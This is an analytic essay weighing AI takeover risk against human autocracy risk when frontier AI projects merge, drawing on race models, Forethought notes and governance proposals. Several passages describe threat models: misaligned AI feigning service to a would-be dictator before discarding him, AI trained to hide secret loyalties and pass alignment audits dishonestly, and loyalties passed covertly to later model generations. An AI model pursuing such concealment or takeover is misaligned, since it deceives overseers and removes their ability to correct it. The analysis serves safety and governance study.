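### Why a coup attempt might cause an AI takeover

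Finnveden also argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI to seize power and can't easily use people to control it, because most people oppose the coup.

A longer reply in defense of *AI-enabled coups* listed what such a plotter might do. He might train advanced AI to work out how to hide its secret loyalty and pass alignment audits dishonestly, which would give it the skills a misaligned system would need. He might deploy AI widely without proper safeguards, or get one company's systems into the military. He might also carry out an AI adviser's plan that he doesn't fully understand and that no one independent has checked. These dangers probably depend on the method, since a company head who builds in secret loyalties needs to train the AI in concealment, while a president who gives open orders to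 military AI does not.

A made-up example shows how φ could be negative. Suppose that in 100 possible worlds, a merger leads to a coup attempt that would not otherwise have happened. Fifty attempts end in lasting human autocracy, 20 end in AI takeover, and 30 fail and leave power spread among many people. Without the attempts, AI would have taken over in 10 of these worlds. The attempts therefore cause 10 more AI takeovers and 50 autocracies, so φ is −10/50, or −0.2. If only 5 attempts ended in AI takeover and 50 still ended in autocracy, φ would be +0.1, the threshold for someone with r = 10. Nobody has data on any of these numbers, and plausible guesses could make φ positive or negative.

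According to the reply, the possibility of human takeover also encourages racing. The winner could gain personal control over everyone, and the losers could end up under someone else's control, so each competitor has more reason to hurry. Racing raises the risk of AI takeover even if no one attempts a coup. After a merger, foreign governments might hurry more if they thought one person could capture the project and then dominate them.

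### When AI uses the dictator

A misaligned AI system might help an ambitious person take over a country, let him appear to rule while it gained more power, and discard him later. The participant who doubted that the danger would pass after a coup raised this case against Finnveden. If the system had found it convenient to work through people during the coup, it would have no reason to stop as soon as the coup succeeded.

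The longer reply described this as a "divide and rule" strategy. Misaligned AI would offer greedy people ways to increase their power, gaining influence itself with each offer. Rules that stop people from seeking power illegitimately would therefore also close off one way AI could take over.

*AI-enabled coups* includes a short story that shows how hard the two cases would be to tell apart. In 2030 the US government centralizes frontier AI development in a single project and puts a Dr. Reeves in charge. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. When he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and eventually combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.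 In the story the adviser is loyal, but a misaligned adviser could have made the same suggestion for its own purposes, and Reeves would have had no human researchers left to ask about it.

Finnveden asked how to classify a case in which AI systems are almost certain to end up in control and are only using a leader who believes he is in charge. If it counts as AI takeover, his argument holds, because genuine human takeovers then happen mostly where AI was obedient. If it counts as human takeover, AI takeover remains likely after the leader's takeover. He noted that the label makes no practical difference to how much coups reduce the danger from AI. Under the break-even rule, the case counts as AI takeover because the leader's control would not last.

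Whether a takeover is labeled human or AI does matter when someone estimates Δh from the probability of a coup. Suppose a merger would add 10 percentage points to the probability of an apparently successful coup, and misaligned AI would really be in control in 3 of those points. Suppose also that none of these 3 points would have been AI takeovers without the merger. Counting all 10 as human autocracy gives an added loss of 10. If an AI takeover is twice as bad as human autocracy (r = 2), the added loss is actually 7 + 2 × 3 = 13. If it is half as bad (r = 0.5), the added loss is 8.5, so the mistake makes the merger look worse than it is.

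### Measures that lower both risks

Finnveden warned that people who think human takeover is only a tenth as bad have to be careful about how measures against coups affect AI takeover. The longer reply agreed that this effect matters, but argued that most of the obvious measures reduce both risks:

- Alignment audits, which search for hidden goals in a model, can find goals that the model developed in training as well as a secret loyalty that someone put there.
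- Security against tampering stops insiders and hackers from changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Measures against inserting secret loyalties also make it harder for misaligned AI, or people it manipulates, to pass its goals on to later systems.
- Limits on what AI systems can do, together with monitoring of their activity, help against a system that serves a plotter and against one that serves itself.
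- Clear rules for AI in government and the military leave less room for either a person or a misaligned system to exploit such a deployment.
- Transparency about what AI can do, and about what developers are using large amounts of computing power for, lets outsiders notice either danger earlier.

The reply was less certain about transparency. Someone who trusts one developer to win the race and solve alignment might worry that transparency would hinder that developer, but the reply did not consider any company or project that trustworthy.

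These measures avoid the trade-off because both kinds of takeover depend on powerful AI acting against the people who are supposed to oversee it. A measure that lowers both a and h reduces the expected loss at every value of r. The extra protection can also come from politics. In Finnveden's example, a government that fears a coup demands many more alignment audits, which also reduces the risk of AI takeover. Davidson suggested in the post that a warning about coups might persuade people to slow AI development even if they see no strong evidence of misalignment.

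Other defenses against coups involve the same trade-off. One commenter pointed out that a leader who fears a coup may put his own allies in charge of AI companies, or race harder against China. Developers sometimes make "helpful-only" models, which carry out any request. Another commenter proposed never producing one, so that every model's own values would lead it to refuse to help with a coup. Someone replied that this was plausible, since developers could briefly adapt a model for particular tests and then delete it. But a critic objected that people could not correct a very powerful AI whose values turned out to be bad, and that such an AI might have to take over first to enforce its values. The proposer conceded that this training would eventually become unsafe without advances in teaching AI good values. At that point, the proposal would lower the risk of human autocracy but raise the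 risk of AI takeover.

The longer reply counted centralization itself as a real tradeoff, guessing that a single project would make human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. People should therefore be wary of opposing a merger to prevent human takeover, or of pushing for one to prevent AI takeover.

Measures that reduce both risks do not settle the choice between a merger and several projects, because several projects could adopt them too. If the measures cut each risk by a fifth under both arrangements, a merger's Δa would fall, for example, from 3 points to 2.4 and its Δh from 4 to 3.2. The break-even r would still be 4/3, though a wrong decision would do a fifth less harm.

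The measures would change the choice only if they worked better under one arrangement than under the other. A single project would be easier to audit in that there would be only one set of frontier models to inspect. But in Davidson's story, no outside organization can find the secret loyalties because the project is so far ahead of everyone else. According to the post, a powerful leader might also remove many of the safeguards, though he could not remove government oversight alone. That oversight helps most when the leader runs a company, because a head of government who controls the project may also control the overseers.

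## What race models say about the misalignment risk a single project removes

Δa, the percentage points of AI takeover risk that a single project removes, depends largely on how competition changes what developers do. Economists and philosophers study this with race models, games in which each developer decides how fast or how carefully to work while its rivals decide the same. The modeller finds an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own, and calculates the chance of disaster there. Subtracting the chance of disaster with one developer from the chance with several gives a value for Δa.

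### A race between teams that can cut corners

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

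A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, reflects how much skill matters. When µ is high, teams differ so much in capability that dropping precautions rarely changes who wins.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain, ε × s × e/µ, equals the loss, ε/n. That gives

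s = µ/(e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
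| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 53% | 67% |

This race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Outside such cases, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

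These formulas don't apply to a lone team, which wins whatever it does. It gains nothing by cutting precautions, so it chooses complete safety. In the model, complete safety rules out disaster by definition, so merging three teams into one would remove the entire risk of 33% to 53%. A real project could take every precaution it knew of and still build misaligned AI. The model therefore gives only an upper bound on the risk that a merger removes by ending the pressure to cut corners. If a0 is 20% and careful work would still leave a risk of 12%, ending that pressure can remove at most 8 percentage points.

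There is a little experimental evidence that rivalry has this effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' position in a simplified race and their opponents' behavior influenced how unsafely they developed. The finding came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and the risk fell only on the player who took it. Every version of the experiment included a rival, so it can't show how the same players would behave alone, and estimating Δa requires that comparison.

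### Several chances to fail

In the original model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If any project's AI could, more projects would mean more risk, even when competition doesn't make anyone careless. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of producing misaligned AI that takes over the world. The chance that five projects all avoid this is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The risk is therefore 22.6% with five projects and 5% with one, so Δa is 17.6 points. If AI takeover and human autocracy are equally bad, a merger breaks even when it adds 17.6 points of autocracy risk.

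*To regulate or not* (2019) models teams with fixed habits. In this model, a larger group of teams is more likely to include at least one that never takes precautions, and that team then wins the race.

The 22.6% figure depends on the projects failing independently. They would probably use similar training methods, read the same research and hire from one another, so a flaw in the standard approach could affect them all. Suppose there is a 4% chance that the standard approach fails for everyone and that, when it works, each project has a separate chance of about 1% of making a fatal mistake. Each project's total risk is still 5%, but the risk with five projects is now 8.9%, and Δa falls from 17.6 points to 3.9. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the number of projects would not affect it.

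Critics of the argument also reply that one safe project can protect the rest. It might share a way of aligning AI, prove to governments that rival systems are dangerous, or use its own AI to stop a misaligned one. If failures are independent, five projects are as safe as one when the well-aligned projects prevent about 78% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen, which lowers the risk from 22.6% to roughly 5%. If takeover were possible only when all five projects failed, the risk would be about one in three million, and a merger would greatly increase it.

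Defenders of the repeated-draws argument answer that attack is easier than defense. People are easy to kill or threaten, and an aligned system that arrives three months before a misaligned one may not have time to build adequate protection. A company may also refuse to share its methods with competitors. If protecting the world means shutting down everyone else's AI development, the safe project would itself centralize control. The argument is therefore strongest for people who think AI at this level greatly favors attackers.

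A single project also takes the misalignment risk repeatedly, because it trains successive generations of AI. If three generations each carry an independent 5% risk, the project's total risk is 14.3%. The argument therefore supports both having fewer projects and training fewer dangerous systems in each one.

### How much a lone developer would slow down

A project without rivals could spend longer on safety at each stage. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much longer, for the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time before the next level of capability, but it also means more months with the dangerous systems that already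 exist.

Gan fitted the model to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three companies get through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The 75% is therefore an input, while the other rows of the table are calculated from the model.

| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
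| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Best common pace, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common pace, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common pace maximizes the labs' joint payoff. Racing labs go faster because each can take the commercial prize from its rivals and each ignores the danger it imposes on them. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least 8.3 points of cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks), while under the common pace 0.25 points is enough. With only one lab, there are no rivals to beat or endanger, so Gan's formula for a racing lab gives the common pace.

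Merging three labs into one would remove 69 percentage points of risk if the single project could take almost six years, but 28 if it could delay by only 12 months. When Gan reran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the common pace lowered that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of about 21 points.

Gan could not fit the model to labs that spend half of their computing power on capability research if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. Many people put the risk below 10%, as Forethought's note does. Gan's figure is conditional on racing at full speed, so it should be higher than an overall estimate, but someone who thinks that even a full-speed race has a 5% risk can't take a value for Δa from this calibration.

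The reductions are so large because Gan assumes that time reliably makes AI safer. In the model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. That rate comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment of how far strict regulation would lower the risk, and nobody has measured it. If researchers learned nothing from the extra months, delay would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and a lone lab would have no reason to slow down.

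Whether extra time helps is disputed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. People who favor racing reply that alignment researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants, so slowing capabilities would also slow safety work. If they are right, much of the benefit of a slower project disappears.

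In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own computing power, so going from three labs to two removes one lab and its computing power, whereas a merger would pool the labs' resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, come closer to a merger by dividing a fixed pool of resources among firms. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, and the risk from AGI rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

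In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, which suggests that a merged project would spend some of its pooled computing power on precautions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, but not that fewer firms are always better.

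### Restraint without a merger

A merger might add little to strict regulation. In Gan's common-pace case, three separate labs that all obey a binding limit on capability research have the same 6% risk as a lone lab, so merging them would not reduce that risk.

Open publication could have the same effect as a merger. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to slow down as a lone lab. Publication would also spread power more widely than a merger. But Gan notes that releases come late in practice, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors could use whatever the labs published.

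Weaker measures reduce the risk less. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that does not limit speed. Gan models the most such audits might achieve as every lab raising its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. With three racing labs, this lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the labs respond by racing faster. If the labs kept a common pace with the same safety spending, the chance would be 4.1%.

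Rivals may also hold back without any rule. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady speed g, where a racing firm's speed is 1. If the more capable firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single rate that summarizes how dangerous it is to race:

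- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so either could happen.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not.

If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, for example, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

A merger matters most in the middle range, where both firms would prefer pacing but may be stuck in a race that neither can end alone. Above that range, fear of disaster can restrain competitors without a merger. Below it, racing is more profitable than pacing for both firms, so a single owner who cared only about profit would make them race too. A government project might still go slower there, because it could count the deaths a disaster would cause as well as the lost profits. That benefit would come from changing what the developer cares about, which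 a government might do through liability or regulation instead.

Secrecy weakens this restraint because a firm that can hide new models for a while before releasing them can build a large lead before the other responds. In much of the middle range, pacing survives only when the delay before release is short. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react to what they learn. Their 2013 result is therefore a poor reason to keep developers from learning about one another's progress if those developers can adjust as they go.

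### When a rival country keeps racing

The risk reductions from merging several developers into one assume that no rival remains, but a merger of Western companies would leave China in the race. In Gan's model, replacing three American labs and one Chinese lab with one project in each country lowers the chance of catastrophe by 28 percentage points, from 81% to 53%, while a single worldwide project would lower it by 75 points, to 6%.

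Gan finds a similar result when one of three labs slows to the common pace and the other two respond as they like. The two rivals cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which Gan calculates is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Neither calculation describes real countries closely, because Gan's labs are equals that compete for a commercial prize. If a country's rival cares more about security than profit, the 27% may overstate what that country's restraint would achieve.

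National rivalry could also be fiercer than commercial rivalry. In the original model, when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Four companies with e = 0.5 and two national projects with e = 1 both give a product of 2, so at µ = 1 the risk is 50% in both cases. If merging the four companies into two national projects doubled the enmity, the merger would not reduce the risk.

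Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that rival states may race even when they expect it to leave them worse off. Investors facing great uncertainty normally gain by waiting, since they can learn from other people's mistakes. But if misaligned AI would ruin both states whoever built it, each state faces the same loss whether it races or waits, so only the prize for arriving first affects its choice. For the same reason, Tan expects that smaller disasters would not deter either state.

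The cancellation requires each state to face the same chance of ruin whether it races or waits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that a disaster hits every team equally. Their teams could still make a disaster less likely by being careful, however. If two racing states are more dangerous than one, a state that slows down lowers its own risk, so it still has a reason to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh think that their results, in which rivals can hold back together, might also apply to the United States and China. Restraint therefore depends largely on whether each side believes that its own caution lowers the risk.

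Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to describe the view they oppose. Two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because racing adds to the risks of takeover, misuse and nuclear war, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes. Even after this change, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0.

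Their case against racing therefore depends on changing the rival's behavior through agreements or deterrence, and they say they are unsure whether a country should race if its opponent certainly will. They also acknowledge that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If that pushed the payoff for mutual racing below 0, a country's best response to a racing rival would be to hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, also challenges the argument that one country must build AGI because otherwise another will, and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom.

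A merged Western project can use its freedom from domestic competition for safety work only if its leaders are willing to slow down while China continues. If they aren't, the merger might speed up the international race, since the project would have more computing power than any of the companies had. The safety benefit would then be smaller and come mainly from having fewer projects that could fail. The added risk of autocracy at home would not shrink with it, because a project racing China still has no domestic rival to check its leaders.

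## What analyses of single-project proposals say about both risks

Race models quantify Δa but leave out a merger's effect on political power. A few researchers have considered both risks together without a formal model. They predict how companies, governments and rival states would react to a single project, and infer whether each risk would rise or fall.

### The case that a single Western project is net bad

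Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's note on a single Western project in December 2024 and updated it in March 2025. They use "centralization" to mean that the US government merges the existing projects or shuts down all but the leading one. They treat "Western" as roughly the same as "American".

Davidson and Hadshar don't expect a merger to lower the risk of AI takeover much, mainly because regulation could slow Western companies even without a merger and China would probably speed up. Teams inside the single project might also race one another. A government that created the project to beat China would find it hard to pause just before superintelligence, even with a bigger lead than separate companies would have had. China might also try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

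Theft also affects Δa. If China can steal a model's weights, it is closer behind than it looks, so the leader has more reason to hurry. But Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a merger would do much to stop China from stealing weights, so most of the benefit of better security falls under "other effects" (e in the formula) rather than Δa.

Readers of the note disputed this. One argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more projects mean more people who can leak. Another thought the comparison should hold the AI's capability fixed rather than the date, because pooled computing power might bring dangerous systems sooner and leave a single project less time to protect them.

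Davidson and Hadshar are more confident about the direction of the effect on power concentration. They call centralization an extreme concentration of power and had seen no plan with safeguards that looked strong enough to offset it, so their best guess is that a single project would be net bad. They also say the overall answer is very unclear and nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

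In terms of the rule r × Δa > Δh, they expect a small Δa and a large Δh. They give no figures, but if Δa were half a point and Δh were 5 points, the project would be worthwhile only if AI takeover were more than ten times as bad as autocracy. If China's response cancelled the safety benefit, no value of r would make the project worthwhile.

### How far the verdict depends on a low takeover risk

One commenter objected that the argument depends on a low probability of AI takeover, since concentrated power is a danger only if humans control the AI.

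The formula h = (1 − a) × c shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a merger raises the conditional concentration risk c from 5% to 10%. The table gives the badness ratio r at which the merger breaks even, for two starting levels of takeover risk and two guesses about how much of that risk the merger removes. All the inputs are invented.

| Takeover risk with several projects | Merger removes a quarter of it | Merger removes a fortieth of it |
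|---|---|---|
| 8% | r = 2.4 | r = 23 |
| 40% | r = 0.4 | r = 3.1 |

Raising the takeover risk from 8% to 40% makes the merger six or seven times easier to justify, because the same fractional reduction removes more percentage points of risk and there are fewer worlds left in which a dictator could rule. The commenter was therefore right that the starting risk matters a great deal, but the merger's effect on the race matters slightly more. Someone who puts the takeover risk at 40% and agrees with Davidson and Hadshar that a merger would barely reduce it still needs an r above 3 to justify the merger.

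Davidson and Hadshar list the takeover risk among the ways they could be wrong. They also concede that competing companies might stay reckless, because good regulation is hard in such a young field, and that China might lack the computing power to speed up. Either possibility would raise Δa.

Other commenters thought that Δa might be much larger, or negative. One expected centralization to slow progress massively, which would give safety researchers more time. He cited fusion research, which he said had advanced quickly in the 1960s, when there were many projects, and slowed drastically after the field centralized. Someone else replied that the materials of the time probably held fusion back, and that the difficulty caused the centralization. Another commenter worried that a president might appoint a leader who neither understood nor cared about the dangers, and that a single project would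 have no rival that was more careful. He found this downside so large that he stopped weighing the benefits.

### What a government project could do about misalignment

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who designed safeguards for a US government project, gives one of the better arguments for a sizeable Δa. AI companies have published safety frameworks naming capabilities that should trigger a pause, but competition weakens these promises. Anthropic's policy, as she described it in 2025, let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could set one set of thresholds and keep to it without losing ground to a domestic rival.

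Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project stop before and after the main training run, before staff use a new model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to show a board that continuing is safe, and the board could approve only by a supermajority. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. She thinks nobody can yet make a watertight safety argument for very advanced models, so a project that followed these rules would have to delay AGI until the science improved.

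The leaders might not accept that delay. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that when tests are inconclusive, fear of a foreign adversary may tempt them to accept some risk of catastrophe. Her thresholds remove the domestic reason to cut corners but not the foreign one, so how much they contribute to Δa depends on how close China is.

She proposes less on power concentration, because she treats it as a separate problem. She suggests a civilian board with authority over technical safety but not over the strategic use of AI. One model for its membership is the body that oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, which has up to five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party. She also wants a plan for responding to an attempted coup inside the project, possibly with an emergency shutdown or military intervention, though it would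 be little use if the president led the coup. She remarks in passing that such a project might tolerate less risk of losing control of AI than of concentrating power, which corresponds to an r above 1 in the rule.

### Control shared among several countries

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill tentatively prefers a project run jointly by a coalition of democracies to a US government project, regulated private companies, or a project under the United Nations. He wants the coalition to have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a short time, mainly so that it can slow down while AI is improving itself. He thinks even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable.

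MacAskill thinks a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each government would fear losing power to the others and would insist on checks. Few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so most of the governments involved would probably resist one who did.

His model is Intelsat, an organization that many governments set up to run communications satellites. The founding members would be the United States, eight allies with close intelligence ties or an essential role in making chips, and no others at first. Several features of the design would make it hard for one government to seize the project:

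- The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win routine decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founding members, so Washington would have to persuade at least five other founding governments.
- Major decisions would include when to deploy a model and what limits to place on its values. Those limits should prevent an AI from being loyal to one country or person.
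- Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States. A president who sent troops into those data centers would still lack the complete model weights, and the allies could switch the machines off. MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse this arrangement. Under his milder alternative, each country could destroy only the chips it owns, so a rogue American government would keep its share.

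The value of the proposal depends on the alternative. Compared with a US government project, a coalition would have a similar monopoly and so a similar chance to slow down, but more governments could block a coup. It would therefore be better at almost any r, provided that slow, bureaucratic decisions didn't undermine safety. When the alternative is well-regulated private companies, concentration of power is one of MacAskill's main hesitations about the proposal. Δh is still positive in that case, so only a real Δa would justify the project.

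He has since grown more doubtful. He now thinks it more likely that AI self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both changes lower his estimate of how much AI takeover risk an international project could remove.

### When competition doesn't keep power spread out

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a situation in which rival companies wouldn't keep one another in check, as part of the case against a merger assumes they do. In this scenario, alignment works, and the first project to build AGI uses it to reach superintelligence very quickly. The project's governing board would decide whom its AI obeys. The project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building similar AI, which would make it a world government in practice. If the project were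 a private company, its chief executive could ignore the shareholders and become a dictator.

In that situation the risk of autocracy is high even with several projects, so a merger adds less to it, and a coalition might even lower it. Forethought uses this to argue for a project led by several democratic governments instead of a company, though it presents the conclusion as weakly held and as only one of many considerations. It prefers democracies partly because of public attitudes to strongman rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

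A coalition also has a drawback in this scenario. A government can monitor a company and take it over before it becomes too powerful, and other countries can threaten a single government. Fewer outsiders could stop a coalition that contained most of the strong countries and the whole chip supply chain. A coalition is therefore more likely to dominate the world, though less likely to become an autocracy if it does. In an invented example, a national project with a 30% chance of dominance and a 25% chance of becoming autocratic if dominant has a 7.5% risk of autocracy, while a coalition with chances of 40% and 10% has a 4% risk.

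Davidson and Hadshar take the danger of one dominant company seriously but think that rules could prevent it without a merger. Their Forethought note suggests outside oversight of how the leader trains and uses its AI, and a duty to offer cheap access to models close to its best. The leader might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one, which would limit its lead. If such rules work, competition keeps h0 low, which leaves more room for a merger to raise it. If AI improves too quickly for regulators to apply them, much of the case against a merger no longer holds.

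### Designs that limit a single project's power

Several designs try to keep the safety benefit of a single project while adding less concentration risk. In the best-developed design, a central project does only pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of building a model) and safety tests, and more than five private companies adapt and sell the models. Only the central project could increase the computing power used for pre-training, so Western companies would not race each other at that stage. But the project couldn't charge the public monopoly prices or steer the technology's uses to its own advantage.

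Davidson and Hadshar also suggest legal limits on the project. Congress could restrict its right to earn money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. The law could also keep it at some distance from the rest of the government and require it to publish its AI's capabilities and its risk analyses.

They object that under any of these designs, a very powerful project could ignore the rules, since its survival wouldn't depend on selling access. The private companies would be in a weak position to resist because they would depend on the project for every new model. They also might not know what the project was doing with a model before they received it.

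How much this objection matters depends on how likely the limits are to fail. Suppose a project removes 2 points of takeover risk and adds 1 point of autocracy risk if its limits hold, but 6 points if its leaders drop them. If takeover and autocracy are equally bad (r = 1), the project breaks even when the limits have a 20% chance of failing, because 80% of 1 plus 20% of 6 is 2. If takeover is twice as bad (r = 2), it breaks even at 60%. The worse people think AI takeover is compared with autocracy, the less reliable they need the limits to be.

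Other designs would spread control without leaving companies to race. One commenter on the note favored an idea he attributed to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which a coalition trains several AGIs at the same time in separate data centers, so that no single group has the only advanced system. A government could also keep the existing companies but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Davidson and Hadshar list this as a good version of the multiple-project world.

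They think the gap between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much bigger than the gap between one project and several. They also point out that both good versions need a competent government, either to run the project or to regulate the companies. Comparing a well-run single project with a badly regulated race is therefore misleading, because a government that couldn't regulate five companies would probably not run one project well either. Estimates of Δa and Δh should assume the same government in both cases.

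### Whether centralization will happen anyway

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that centralization is inevitable, though they agree with some people's argument that if it were, the useful work would be to make the single project a good one. Rising training costs push toward fewer projects but not necessarily only one, because if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second company can split the revenue and still make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. And a government that wants influence over AI for national security can use defense contracts or partnerships with private companies.

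By early December 2026, events in the United States fitted their view better than the case for inevitability. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told employees in October about three possible endgames for advanced AI, and The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* gives more detail. He apparently favored having an international agency audit AI developers, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Under what he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the leading laboratories would merge or work through one international consortium, which would supply models to its member countries. In the third endgame, which he called terrible, one company with self-improving AI would become rich and powerful enough to "melt everyone else's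 GPUs", the chips its rivals need. That would be centralization without a merger, so its probability should be counted among the risks of leaving several projects to compete. OpenAI planned to decide within a year which path to support, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con* (2026).

At the end of November, OpenAI publicly opposed a single winner, arguing in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. It also proposed limiting how far AI may surpass people and adopting common safety standards so that cautious developers don't fall behind. If the standards worked, they would lower a0 without raising h0. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to oppose a merger. According to Inc. Russia, it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

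The closest the companies came to joint work was a standards body that would not train models. In September, OpenAI said it was creating the body with Anthropic and Google, modeled on the organization through which US brokers regulate themselves (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). In October they still disagreed on important questions, Inc. Russia reported, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected that such rules would mostly protect the market leaders.

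AI companies had also asked for an antitrust exemption so they could cooperate on safety. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, calls the request dubious. An exemption could make it easier for rivals to agree to slow down. A broad exemption would also remove one of the legal barriers to a monopoly that Davidson and Hadshar rely on. The column also mentions that several developers had committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science. They would contribute to shared research while continuing to compete on their own models.

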